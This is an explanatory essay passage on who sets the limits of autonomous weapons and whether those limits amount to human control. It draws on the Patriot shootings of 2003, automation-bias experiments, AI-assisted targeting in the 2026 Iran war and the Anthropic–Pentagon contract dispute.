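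Sari thinks that if the operators had satisfied themselves that the zone held no civilians, they had already distinguished soldiers from civilians, and the drones did not need to. In that case, a well-chosen boundary made up for a crude target profile, and the drones were less autonomous than the headlines suggested. Large stretches of the front are practically empty of civilians, although the reports do not establish that this zone was.

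But a zone without civilians can still contain civilian houses, as well as soldiers who are wounded or trying to surrender, whom the law protects. None of the limits Kokhanovskyy described would have stopped a drone from attacking any of these unless its software could recognise them, and nothing published suggests that it could.

The evidence is weak because the whole story rests on one man's account. Sari finds it odd that anyone would test a weapon without collecting data on how it performed, or would use live warheads when harmless ones could have shown whether the drones found their targets. Small Wars Journal notes that Kyiv has not confirmed the trial, and that weapons with little or no data link may leave no operator logs or video. That would make it very hard to check whether the drones in this trial stayed inside their zone or what the soldiers were doing when they died.

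Ukraine officially forbids its drones to target people fully autonomously in the final stage of an attack. Tom's Hardware reports that officials at the London event indicated the government was discussing with defence companies whether to loosen the rule. Such a rule restricts what units may do with a drone, but it does not limit what the drone can do once somebody has switched it to autonomous mode.

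### Limits in a supplier's contract

A company that supplies AI to an armed force may add limits of its own. In 2026 such limits led to an open dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic. Anthropic would let the military use its Claude AI models, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or for killing without human involvement, according to Open Magazine's *The Claude War*. The Pentagon insisted on being free to use Claude for any lawful purpose. A $200 million contract collapsed, and the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk. That label more typically goes to companies with suspected ties to hostile governments, according to *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'* (Croxton, 2026).

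Anthropic sued in March, and on 27 August Judge Rita Lin blocked the Pentagon's designation of the company as a supply chain risk, calling it "illegal and baseless" (Mills, 2026, *Judge Blocks Pentagon Blacklist of Anthropic Over AI Use*). Lin left the Pentagon free to stop buying Claude, on the principle that customers and suppliers can each refuse what the other asks for (Popular AI, 2026, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*). On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation, with one judge dissenting. It found "ample support" for the Pentagon's decision, and Anthropic was considering what to do next (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). The two rulings came in separate cases, since appeals from Lin's court in California go to a different court.

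A contract term is a promise by the customer, which the supplier can enforce by going to court or withdrawing the product. If an officer breaks the promise and uses the software to direct an autonomous attack, nothing in the weapon stops the attack, and on a classified network the supplier may never hear of it. A technical limit, such as a locked search boundary, works at the moment of the attack, whether or not the officer agrees with it.

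One advantage of the contract is that its terms can refer to things no sensor measures. Lawyers can apply the term "no killing without a human decision", even if they will dispute borderline cases, but a missile's seeker cannot detect whether a human decided. Suppliers can turn part of such a term into a technical limit by training a model to refuse certain requests, though this will not prevent every prohibited use. For example, a model that labels vehicles in a photograph may receive no information about whether an analyst or a missile will act on the labels.

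According to Mills, the Pentagon argued that Anthropic's position created unacceptable operational uncertainty. This argument has some merit, because an air force can test a locked boundary before it buys the weapon and plan around it, whereas a dispute about what a contract allows could begin in the middle of a campaign. But the same objection applies to any limit that people must interpret, including most of the law of war.

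### Three configurations

The weapons described so far differ in many ways, which makes it hard to see the effect of who sets the limits. Three simplified configurations isolate that effect. All use the same sensors and recognition software, with the same error rates.

- **Configuration A:** The designer fixes every limit. For example, the weapon searches within 10 kilometres of its launch point for two hours and attacks any of five types of vehicle. Its user decides only whether, when and where to launch it.
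- **Configuration B:** A commander sets the area, the time and the type of target for each mission. There is no link after launch, so nobody can change these limits or stop an attack.
- **Configuration C:** The commander sets the same limits as in B, and a link lets an operator veto an attack. If the operator does nothing, the attack goes ahead.

The original Harpy is close to B, and Harpy NG in its supervised mode is close to C. Ukraine's trial, as Kokhanovskyy described it, also resembles B, but he mentioned no restriction on the type of target. If the link fails in C, the weapon behaves as it would in B unless its designer has made it stop.

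## What operators can control after launch

Configuration C has a link, so its operator can veto an attack that nobody foresaw when setting the limits. A veto is one of four forms of operator control. The US Army's Patriot, a ground-based system that shoots down aircraft and missiles, offers three of the four, according to *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017). Hawley is an Army psychologist with more than 35 years' experience of such systems.

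| Form of control | What happens if the operator does nothing | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of each attack | The weapon holds fire | Patriot in semi-automatic mode |
| Veto within a time window | The weapon attacks | Patriot in automatic mode |
| Abort | The attack continues to impact | A Patriot interceptor already in flight |
| Redirection | The weapon continues to its original target | Tactical Tomahawk, a US Navy cruise missile |

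All four controls need a working communications link. Jamming the link stops an attack that needs an operator's approval, but not one that the operator can only veto. Whoever chooses between approval and veto therefore also decides what the weapon will do when an enemy cuts the link.

The operator also needs time to notice the attack, judge the target and send an order while the weapon can still act on it. This time runs short quickly when there are several attacks at once. If a group of drones starts an attack every 20 seconds and an operator needs 30 seconds to check each one, the operator can check only two in three, and the rest go ahead unexamined when the operator has only a veto.

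Information about the target matters as much as time. A symbol on a screen shows what the software has concluded, but the operator needs another source, such as video, a second kind of sensor or a call to headquarters, to check whether that conclusion is right.

Operators must also have the authority to refuse. If the rules treat the software's classification as reason enough to fire, or if operators expect to be punished for letting a real missile through, they have little freedom to use their veto button.

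### Automation bias

Automation bias is undue trust in a machine's advice. It can lead people to miss a problem because the machine did not flag it, or to follow a wrong recommendation despite evidence against it.

*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) reports an experiment in which 80 students monitored instruments in a simulated cockpit. Some had a computer that alerted them to events and recommended responses, and they knew it was not perfectly reliable. When it failed to flag an event, they responded correctly 59 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent for students who had no computer. When it recommended something wrong, they followed it about 65 per cent of the time, even though reliable instruments contradicted it.

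*Overtrust in AI recommendations about whether or not to kill* (Holbrook et al., 2024) reports two experiments in a setting closer to weapons use. More than 500 participants identified targets in a simulated drone mission and decided whether to fire. An AI then agreed or disagreed with them at random. When it disagreed, participants reversed their identification 58 per cent of the time in one experiment and 67 per cent in the other. After the AI's advice, their accuracy fell from about 70 per cent to about 50 per cent. However, they had seen the images only briefly, and people who are unsure of what they saw have some reason to defer.

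Some people defer more than others. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked about 9,000 adults in nine countries to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones. Participants made a choice, saw a suggestion from a human analyst or an AI, and could then change their answer. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge were the most prone to automation bias, which levelled off among the most knowledgeable. A short introductory course might therefore make an operator too trusting. But these were members of the public answering a survey, and a trained crew that believes a missile is coming towards it may behave differently.

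Mary (Missy) Cummings, the engineer who favours certifying weapons through testing, studied the people who would redirect Tactical Tomahawks in flight. Her test of a simple decision aid for this job suggested a risk of automation bias. In another simulation, she gave controllers a map of every missile and target, with a bar showing each missile's remaining time and fuel. They also had a chat window, and some became so absorbed in it that they neglected the missiles.

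In *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*, Cummings (2006) warns that a screen that seems authoritative can become a "moral buffer", which lets its users feel less responsible for the harm they do.

Many researchers suspect that people rely more on automation under time pressure. *Effects of Time Pressure on the Use of an Automated Decision Support* (Boussemart, Donmez and colleagues) describes an experiment on this hypothesis, in which planners matched missiles to missions under changing time limits. The Patriot crews of 2003 faced a much harsher version of the same problem.

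### The Patriot shootings of 2003

On 23 March 2003, three days into the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot missile hit a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait and killed both crew members. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry.

The Patriot crew had been watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles. Their display marked a track heading straight at them as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar emissions much as Harpy does. Patriot sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) query, a radio signal that a friendly aircraft's equipment should answer automatically, and got no reply. The track met all the classification criteria, and the rules of engagement allowed the crew to fire in self-defence. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired.

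The British board found eight contributory factors. The classification criteria in Patriot's computer were broad enough to cover anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, and the Tornado fitted them as it began its descent. The board thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq. The crew's training had taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, but had not focused on recognising false alarms. If the crew had waited, the Tornado's flight path would have changed and Patriot would probably have reclassified it.

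The Patriot crew also knew little about what else was in the sky. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they relied on a radio relay through a neighbouring battery. The board called this "autonomous" operation, meaning that the battery was working apart from its headquarters, not that the weapon chose its own targets. The battery had not loaded the codes for an unencrypted form of IFF that all coalition aircraft used. The Tornado's encrypted IFF had a fault, probably a power failure, that the aircrew did not know about. Planners had also set the Tornado's route home without considering where the Patriot batteries were.

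The American investigation put more weight on the IFF failure. It concluded that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense", had followed procedures and had not been negligent, according to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). That seems fair to the crew, but the British list is more useful for preventing another accident, because IFF equipment will sometimes fail, and correcting several of the other factors might have saved the Tornado even with the IFF failure.

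After this shooting, commanders ordered batteries to put their launchers on standby. Patriot could stay in automatic mode but couldn't fire until somebody returned a launcher to ready, which was supposed to give people a chance to check the target again. On 2 April, while this order was in force, Patriot shot down a US Navy F/A-18 near Karbala and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

There are two accounts of how US missiles came to shoot down a US Navy jet. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) describes the findings of US Central Command, which ran the Iraq war. Central Command found that two batteries and a command centre each mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile. Each one's report made the others more confident, and the centre ordered the launch of two missiles.

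In Hawley's account, interference between radars had produced a false missile track. The officer directing the battle ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready", intending only to prepare them. But the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor turned on its own seeker, found no ballistic missile, and homed in on the F/A-18.

These accounts are partly compatible, since in automatic mode an order to ready the launchers amounted to an order to fire. But if Hawley is right, the second look that commanders had added was worse than useless, because the officer who was supposed to take it unknowingly set off the attack. An Army board recommended reprimanding the officer for not aborting the interceptor in flight. Hawley thought this was hindsight bias, and Central Command eventually decided not to discipline anyone.

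A Defense Science Board task force (2005) examined Patriot's record in the whole campaign. Patriot had engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles, with eight successes and one probable success, while coalition aircraft made some 41,000 flights, more than 4,000 for each missile engaged. Patriot's largely automatic procedures suited a heavy missile attack, but the task force called them a poor match for these conditions.

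Two mistaken shootings in 41,000 flights is a rate of about one in 20,000. Engineers would need around 60,000 independent trials without a failure to show that the rate was no higher than that, by the method used earlier for clean test records. But two of the eleven targets that Patriot engaged were friendly aircraft, so a crew looking at an alarm would have been right to suspect a mistake. Their training had taught them to trust the alarm instead.

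### The designers' share and the operators' share

| Who | What they did or left undone |
|---|---|
| Designers | Wrote very broad criteria for recognising missiles; built an automatic mode that gave operators few points at which to influence an engagement |
| Commanders, planners and trainers | Taught crews to trust the system; deployed a battery without its communications equipment; set loose rules of engagement and unsafe routes; relied on standby as a safeguard |
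| Crews and the officer directing them | Fired at the Tornado without waiting; readied launchers that were in automatic mode; did not abort the interceptor |

The boundary between the first two rows is uncertain. Designers had to give Patriot some criteria, but adapting those criteria to Iraq was a job for people who knew which missiles Iraq had.

A contractor's engineer told Hawley that the logic of Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, a 1970s system built to stop nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot operates at much lower altitudes, among aircraft, where misidentification is far more likely. When the Army first fielded Patriot in 1984, it told units not to use the automatic mode. It changed its mind after using the mode against Iraqi Scud missiles in 1991, and then reduced crews' experience and training.

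The Army also had warnings. Hawley had described the dangers in an unpublished 1992 paper. CBS-11 News (2004) reported that a Patriot unit's radars in Jordan had shown friendly aircraft as incoming missiles months earlier, and that nobody had alerted operators elsewhere.

The crews' share was therefore small, although it included the final act in each case. Ding (2024) traces military accidents like these back to how armed forces buy and develop software, often with little feedback from its future users. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) goes further, arguing that the conditions for meaningful oversight are largely fixed once a system is in the field. The Patriot case supports only part of that claim, because designers had fixed the automatic mode but commanders could have changed the training, the routes and the rules of engagement at any time.

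### AI-recommended targets in Iran

When the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, both used the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that processes intelligence and helps officers find and choose targets. Maven is a decision aid, not an autonomous weapon, but its use in Iran is relevant to human approval of targets because an officer may trust its recommendations as readily as a Patriot crew trusted its system.

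American and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran war with Maven's help and 13,000 within a month, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). That first day averaged about one target every 86 seconds, but individual officers may have had longer to approve each one because many worked in parallel and had probably prepared part of the list long before. Former officials told O'Connor that the software had largely worked as programmed but that the people behind it might not be able to keep up. Critics gave a similar warning at a hearing in Washington that September (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

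On the first morning of the war, missiles struck a primary school in Minab, Iran. Airwars (2026), which records civilian deaths, counts at least 157 people killed, most of them children. American investigators considered whether AI was to blame, but officials thought ordinary human error was more likely, according to Oman Observer's *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says*.

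Three sources later told CNN that officials had, for the sake of "expediency", ignored repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence, even though the targeting platform itself contained alerts, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). If so, this failure was almost the reverse of automation bias, because people disregarded a warning from their software.

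In October the retired general David Petraeus said he believed that a person had made the final decision, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). The Pentagon had still not published its inquiry. Without it, outsiders cannot tell who approved the school as a target, what that person saw or how long the check took. Even if Petraeus is right that a person decided, that is little evidence of how well the target was checked.

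### When a veto adds protection

The value of a veto depends on how often the operator can examine an attack, spot a mistake and get the order through. Suppose a group of weapons starts 100 attacks on the wrong targets. The operator has time to examine two in three, the link works nine times in ten, and the operator has a 60 per cent chance of spotting each mistake. If these chances are independent, the veto stops

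100 × 2/3 × 0.9 × 0.6 = 36

and the other 64 attacks go ahead. If automation bias reduces the chance of spotting a mistake to 10 per cent, the veto stops only six.

Requiring approval protects much better against mistaken attacks, even with the same operator and link. Only 60 of the 100 mistaken attacks would get as far as a decision, and at the original detection rate of 60 per cent the operator would wrongly approve 24. But requiring approval would also block at least 40 of every 100 correct attacks, which is why armed forces facing a fast enemy often prefer a veto.

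A veto adds most when the operator has information that the weapon lacks. Someone watching live video may see a tank crew surrendering, which the weapon would not detect at any confidence threshold. A veto adds least when the screen shows only the software's conclusion, such as the missile symbol shown to the crew that shot down the Tornado. Extra reports don't help much if they share a source of error. Reports from the two batteries near Karbala seemed to confirm each other, but the batteries were the same type of system, and similar radars and software can make similar mistakes.

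A veto exists in name only if the operator lacks any one of the four requirements. The United States has long required "positive human control" of automated air defences, but Hawley found that officials often considered little more than "a warm body" at the controls to be enough. He concluded that an automated system with a badly trained crew is, in practice, fully automated. *Meaning-less Human Control* examines the Patriot shootings alongside three cases in which air-defence crews shot down airliners, in 1988, 2014 and 2020.

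Supporters of operator control can reply that these are failures of practice, which armed forces can correct through better training, better interfaces and a slower tempo. The Army corrected some of them after 2003. It accepted that Patriot could be wrong, added checks before firing, and taught crews how to question a classification. The Defense Science Board also recommended changes to the software and displays to give operators more control.

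By 2017 the Army had not substantially lengthened the training, and similar mistakes still occurred in tests when events did not follow the script. The general who asked Hawley to investigate the shootings had described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley doubted that any amount of training could make people good at watching a machine that is nearly always right.

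Better interfaces can help, for instance by showing the evidence against a classification as well as the classification. However, *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a study from Georgetown University's CSET, found that the design of cockpit systems contributes to automation bias even among highly trained airline pilots. It recommended standards for how well users must understand a system before they operate it.

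Slowing down is probably the most reliable of the three remedies, but it isn't always possible. After the F/A-18 shooting, Patriot crews could fire only with specific permission from the Air Force, even in self-defence. Hawley thought this effectively took Patriot out of the fight, because a ballistic missile often arrives before anyone can get permission. He still favoured a high level of automation against large missile attacks, which could overwhelm human operators. A building on a target list, by contrast, will usually still be there an hour later, so officers choosing such targets normally have time to check how old their intelligence is. If they don't, it is usually because a commander has decided how many targets to strike that day.

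## Whether limits set in advance count as human control

Operators often add little protection after launch, and with the original Harpy there is no operator to add any. If people control such attacks at all, they must do it through the limits they set beforehand. The argument that they do has four premises, although no single author states them in quite this form:

1. People control an attack if they determine what the weapon will strike and what it will leave alone, whether or not they are watching.
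2. Limits set in advance do determine this, because a weapon only carries out rules that people have given it.
3. The people who set the limits know enough about the weapon and the place to foresee, within reason, what it will strike.
4. Those people answer for the result.

If all four premises are true, a weapon can be under human control without a radio link. Critics who want a person to decide on each attack deny premise 1. Those who worry about surprises after launch deny premise 3, and those who expect everyone involved to blame someone else deny premise 4.

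"Limits set in advance" also covers both the limits a commander sets for a mission and the limits a designer fixes in the weapon. People often conflate the two. Setting either kind may be a way of exercising control, but showing this for one would not show it for the other. Configurations A and B separate the two cases, because the designer fixes every limit in A, while a commander sets the limits for each mission in B.

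### Software as a form of human control

In *Autonomous weapons and human control* (2018), an essay on the Red Cross's law blog, Tim McFarland makes the boldest case for counting limits set in advance as human control, under the heading "Autonomous control is human control". He argues that people write an autonomous weapon's software, which, barring malfunctions, determines when the weapon attacks and how it responds to changes around it. Operators therefore control the weapon through its software, and it doesn't take over from them. In his view, an armed force that uses such a weapon replaces a decision made at the time with a decision process that people specified earlier.

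This argument supports designers' limits at least as well as commanders' limits, since designers write most of the software. On its own, though, it would also imply that people control a weapon that attacks everything that moves, because people would have written that software too. If people wrote the rules, then somebody made choices, but it does not follow that anybody could foresee the results.

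McFarland also has a stricter requirement, which avoids this objection. Under it, meaningful control means taking whatever human or technical measures are needed to ensure that the operation follows the commander's intent and the law. Software may be enough for some attacks, while others may need a lot of direct human involvement. But this version makes control depend more on the commander than on the programmer, and the software in A cannot follow an intention that its user has no way of entering.

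Many people object to autonomous weapons on other grounds, for instance that being killed by one is an affront to human dignity. McFarland suggests that if those arguments succeed, states should require human involvement for its own sake and not call it control. This seems right, since someone could accept that a commander controls B and still want to ban it.

### Tools that extend a person's will

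Nathan Wood (2026), of Hamburg University of Technology, starts with the example of an office thermostat. Somebody sets it to 72 degrees Fahrenheit, and it runs the heating by itself. If a visitor with a medical condition falls ill because the room is too cold, the person who set the thermostat was still in control of it but forgot about the visitor.

Wood thinks an autonomous weapon can work the same way. Suppose a soldier wants to destroy every armoured vehicle in one grid square and launches a weapon that can do so. The weapon hits each vehicle because the soldier wanted those vehicles destroyed, so it is a "will-extending" system. The soldier must be competent, which means knowing the weapon well enough to foresee its effects and restrict them. If the weapon can tell tanks from cars but not from bulldozers, a competent soldier might keep it away from farmland and building sites, or send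 it at night, when farmers are indoors but enemy tanks are still in the field.

"Will-offloading" systems, by contrast, lead people to hand over their judgement. Wood's main example is software that recommends targets. Its users see the recommendation before they have formed a view, and may simply defer to it. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (2020) quotes an American delegation making a similar point to the CCW's expert group, that an operator who approves strikes by reflex exercises "little, if any, judgment". By this standard, the commander in B may have more control than an officer who clicks through forty suggested targets. However, a commander could also launch B with whatever search area the planning software offered by default, so the distinction depends on how people use a system as well as on the kind of system.

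Wood's argument rests on the choices made by the people who deploy the weapon, including the place, time, sensors, thresholds and target lists. Built-in limits also count, but mainly because the deployer picks a weapon whose limits suit the task. The weapon can't extend a designer's intention about this particular attack, because a designer who finished work years earlier had none. So in A, the argument works only if the user knows the fixed limits and wants what they allow. If the user wants to destroy only rocket launchers, which are one of A's five vehicle types, the weapon will still attack the other four.

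Wood also requires surprisingly little for control. On this view, someone who fires a gun blindly into the air has meaningful control of the gun and is using it criminally. That is hard to reconcile with the demand for competence, since the shooter has little idea where the bullets will land. Wood's view also leaves the rules of IHL to impose most of the restrictions that diplomats wanted "meaningful human control" to impose.

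### Control spread over many people

Those who demand a well-informed person at the trigger assume that ordinary weapons are fired by one. Merel Ekelhof tested this assumption in *Autonomous weapons* (2018), on the same Red Cross blog, using the case of an F-16 pilot who has to bomb a military compound on a cloudy, rainy night.

Other people have already found the compound, checked that it is a lawful target, estimated the civilian harm and recommended satellite-guided bombs. The pilot reads this in a briefing, loads the coordinates, flies to the release area and presses a switch at about the moment the computer indicates. The pilot does not gather intelligence or analyse the law, and will probably never see the compound. Ekelhof concludes that control in conventional targeting is already spread across many people, and that the better question is how the armed force as a whole controls its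 critical decisions.

This is a good reply to anyone who compares autonomous weapons with an imaginary pilot who decides everything, but it doesn't show that B is controlled as well as the F-16 attack. Several people shared the decision to attack the compound, and they examined it before choosing it, whereas nobody has examined the particular truck that B will hit. Ekelhof also notes that her example is a planned attack, and that the pilot's role may be very different when targets appear unexpectedly. Weapons that search for their own targets are mostly useful against unexpected targets.

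Umbrello (2021), in *Coupling levels of abstraction in understanding meaningful human control of autonomous weapons*, extends the F-16 case to include the weapon's designers. Planners supply the intentions and legal limits, and designers make the weapon respond to them. Both are needed, because commanders are left with an opaque weapon if the design is poor, and engineers have to guess what commanders will need if there is no planning. Umbrello argues that even full autonomy is unproblematic if both are in place. Changing situations are what worry most critics, however, and Umbrello makes a large concession by accepting that planning may not be enough in them, especially for weapons on the ground. Umbrello hopes that better design can fill the gap.

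Lena Trabucco, writing for the Modern War Institute, imagines a case that shows why one might look beyond the operator when judging human control. An armed drone asks permission to strike a vehicle that is about to enter a residential area. The drone fires while the operator is still deliberating, killing six noncombatants. Most people would ask whether the operator had control, but Trabucco also asks about the developers who built the drone and the planner who had authorised it to strike in remote areas.

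Just Security's *Embedded Human Judgment in the Age of Autonomous Weapons* extends this to the weapon's whole life cycle. In its account, developers choose the training data and design the operator's screen. Commanders decide whether to use the weapon and under what constraints, which can matter more than a last-minute intervention. Operators guide and observe the weapon and can stop it, but in some ways they have the least control.

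It is hard to show that the stages add up to meaningful control, and Trabucco expressly declines to say that they do. In A, the designer knows what confuses the software, and the user knows there is a tractor factory down the road. If neither tells the other, their knowledge doesn't combine into control of the attack. The life-cycle view is most convincing where test results, warnings and local intelligence reach the person who decides to launch.

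### Certification instead of control

In *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2019), Cummings, an engineer and former Navy fighter pilot, calls meaningful human control ill-defined and possibly a red herring. She proposes replacing it with "meaningful human certification".

Cummings draws on two American mistakes. In 1994, F-15 pilots over northern Iraq mistook two US Army helicopters for Iraqi ones and shot them down, killing all 26 people on board. One investigation found that 130 human errors contributed. In 1999, an American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade because the CIA had supplied the wrong coordinates for the intended target, a warehouse about 500 yards away. Cummings concludes that people decide badly under time pressure, so the most meaningful control is deciding beforehand which targets to attack and under what conditions.

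She wants a senior person to certify that the target is legitimate, and engineers to certify that the weapon can identify and engage it with better odds than a human. In 2019 she thought that the Tomahawk cruise missile met this standard against fixed, well-mapped targets, but that weapons relying on machine learning to recognise moving targets did not. Her view of the technology may be out of date. She also admitted that engineers did not know how to carry out such a certification, and even 300 trials without a failure would not rule out a failure rate of 1 per cent.

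A and B have identical sensors, software and error rates, so design-level certification would give them the same result under the same conditions. That suggests it measures reliability rather than control. Planners certify the particular target for a Tomahawk, but no one does this for A or B, so the case for either weapon would rest much more heavily on its test results.

### What a designer cannot know

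*Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2021) compares control of a weapon with an archer's shot. An expert archer senses the changing wind and shoots during a lull. The archer controls the shot, even though nobody can steer the arrow after its release. The commander in B can be like this archer, though the weapon takes much longer to reach its target. The designer in A is more like the person who made the bow, who knows its range but not who will be standing behind the target.

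Suppose farmers in one district have bought old army trucks of a type on A's fixed list. The engineers made no mistake when they drew up the list, because only the army drove those trucks then. The commander in B can remove that type for this mission, but the user of A can only launch the weapon anyway or do without it.

Fixed limits are still useful because they make a weapon's behaviour easier for its user to predict, and they can restrain a reckless commander. They are like a speed limiter on a lorry, which prevents some accidents but doesn't drive. The user of A also keeps some control by choosing the launch point, which determines where the circle of about 314 square kilometres lies. Over an empty sea, that may be all the control B's commander would have wanted, but it comes from the user's choice of where and when to launch, not from the designer alone.

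| Argument | Support for a commander's mission limits as control | Support for a designer's fixed limits as control |
|---|---|---|
| McFarland | Yes, if they carry out the commander's intent | Yes, but much weaker on the stricter requirement |
| Wood | Yes, if the commander is competent | Only through a user who knows and wants them |
| Ekelhof | Yes, as part of the targeting process | Little, since that process concerns particular operations |
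| Umbrello | Yes, together with suitable design | Only together with operational planning |
| Life-cycle view | Yes, as one stage | Yes, as one stage |
| Cummings | Yes, in deciding on targets and conditions | No; tests show reliability |

### Control over individual attacks

Human Rights Watch and the group Article 36 reject even the commander's claim. Human Rights Watch wrote in 2016, in a passage Wood quotes, that people should control "individual attacks, not simply overall operations". Neither A nor B meets this standard, and C may not either. According to Trabucco, Article 36 originally wanted an operator to initiate the attack by a positive action. In C, the attack goes ahead if the operator does nothing.

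Wood calls this a ban in disguise, which is a little unfair because Human Rights Watch openly wants a ban. A better objection is that the rule would cover too much. Requiring direct control of every attack would forbid automatic defences against missiles, which few people want to give up, and perhaps also shells that release several warheads at separate targets. Supporters could make an exception for defences, but they would then have to explain why limits set in advance are good enough there and nowhere else. They might point to the simple target profiles and short engagements, but that would concede that some limits can provide control.

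Wood also argues that an "attack" in law can be an operation larger than a single strike. If so, a commander who approves one of B's missions might have approved the attack. Two official Dutch advisory bodies, in *Autonomous Weapon Systems: The Need for Meaningful Human Control* (2015), agreed that a series of directly related attacks counts as one when weighing civilian harm. But they added that the law forbids treating an area as a single target if it contains only a few scattered military targets among a concentration of civilians. A commander therefore could not send B over such a town and treat everything it struck there as one attack.

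### The Dutch position and its critics

The same 2015 Dutch report is the best-known official defence of control through planning. It distinguished a narrow loop, in which a weapon selects and attacks a target, from the "wider loop" of the whole targeting process. That process has six steps, which include setting the commander's objectives at the start, choosing targets and forces, and assessing the results at the end. The report argued that people could be outside the narrow loop and still make the necessary legal judgements in the wider one.

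In its reply, the Dutch government counted both programming the target features and deciding to deploy the weapon as human contributions to the wider loop. This treated the designer's claim and the commander's claim as one, although engineers may do the programming long before a commander decides to deploy the weapon. In parliament, the green-left party GroenLinks objected that the government should insist on at least a person on the loop. The government answered that autonomous weapons were under meaningful control if people used them responsibly, while "fully autonomous" ones were not.

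In their 2019 report *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems “Meaningful”?*, Amoroso and Tamburrini called the wider-loop approach overly permissive. They accepted that it has some use when planners know that a target exists and can map it with reasonable certainty, but found it largely unhelpful for targets of opportunity and deeply problematic around civilians. A state owes those civilians a duty of care throughout the attack, but its people can no longer influence what happens after launch. Amoroso and Tamburrini thought this especially serious for loitering weapons such as Harpy NG, because the conditions that justified the launch may change while the weapon is still searching. They also cited a 2019 Red Cross statement that control in the wider loop did not adequately capture what IHL requires.

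The Dutch advisers had a partial answer. They thought commanders could lawfully deploy such weapons only when it was almost certain that no violation would follow, and that a longer gap between activation and attack called for more restraint. On that view, sending B to loiter over a crowded town would be unlawful from the start. The two sides therefore disagree more about deserts and open sea than about towns, because there the advisers thought good planning was enough, while their critics still wanted a person to approve the strike.

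The advisers later changed their recommendations. *Autonomous Weapon Systems: The Importance of Regulation and Investment* (2021) called for a ban on fully autonomous weapons, defined as those that select and engage specific targets "without human involvement". It also called for human control at every stage from design to use. It is unclear whether this would ban B. Setting the area and target type looks like involvement, but one passage on machine learning treats a weapon that nobody can stop as lacking meaningful control.

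In June 2022 the Dutch ministers of foreign affairs and defence, Hoekstra and Ollongren (2022), accepted the call for a ban but wanted to exempt Patriot and Goalkeeper, a ship's defensive gun. They wrote that human control could be exercised at various stages of a weapon's life cycle and regarded limits on targets, duration and area as a good basis for regulation. They declined to define meaningful human control because the degree required would differ between situations such as a missile attack at sea and fighting in a city. Their position moved towards the life-cycle view but still allowed for control through planning.

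### When the situation changes after launch

Wood compares unexpected events after launch to wind blowing a bullet off course. People can control the process that leads to an outcome but cannot fully control the outcome. Longer delays call for more precautions, but they do not by themselves remove control.

The comparison with wind fits some surprises better than others. Wind makes a shot miss a target that somebody chose. But if refugees drive into B's search area in trucks that match its target profile, the weapon may hit what it aimed at, even though the commander approved attacks on such trucks only because no civilians were there.

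A time limit restricts how long this can go on, and how well it works depends on who sets it. Suppose civilian vehicles enter an area at random, on average once every *m* hours. The chance that at least one arrives during a search of *t* hours is

1 − e^(−*t*/*m*)

In a desert with one arrival every 100 hours, A's fixed two-hour search has about a 2 per cent chance of overlapping with an arrival. Near a market town with one arrival every four hours, the chance is about 39 per cent. The designer's limit is the same in both places. B's commander could cut the search near the town to 15 minutes, which lowers the chance to about 6 per cent, or decide that even this risk is too high.

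The commander needs a fair estimate of *m* to do this, and the estimate may be wrong. If a battle elsewhere suddenly drives a whole town's residents onto the road, B will carry on until its time runs out. The commander controlled the plan but cannot respond to the change. Whether that still counts as control of the attack depends largely on how foreseeable the change was and how much harm the weapon could do before it stopped.

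### Who answers for a harm nobody foresaw

If humans control a weapon through decisions made in advance, the people who make those decisions should be responsible for them. The 2015 Dutch report argued that autonomous weapons shift accountability without creating a gap. Activation is the last moment when anyone can consider distinction, proportionality and precautions, so the commander who decides to deploy the weapon is accountable for that decision, and the person who activates it may be too. A commander who used a weapon in conditions it was not developed for, or gave it to badly trained operators, could be reckless.

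The report acknowledged that commanders are normally responsible for failing to prevent or punish the crimes of subordinates, but that a weapon is not a subordinate and cannot be punished. It also acknowledged a possible gap at the International Criminal Court, where most scholars think recklessness is not enough for a conviction. National courts can usually fill that gap, because national legal systems have rules for people who knowingly accept a serious risk.

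Those rules don't settle cases where nobody was reckless. The Dutch advisers thought that commanders could not escape blame by pointing to a weapon's complexity, because complexity was a reason for restraint. That argument works for a weapon known to be unpredictable, but less well for one that passed thorough tests and had a flaw no one suspected. Amoroso and Tamburrini feared that commanders, programmers, manufacturers and legal reviewers could each plead a limited role in the decision. After a Patriot shot down the F/A-18 in 2003, Central Command did not discipline anyone.

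A makes this problem worse than B does. The designer who chose A's limits is the furthest from the attack, so it would be hard to prove that the designer knew what would happen. The user who launched A can say that someone else set the limits. B's commander chose the area, the time and the target type, and so would find it much harder to blame someone else.

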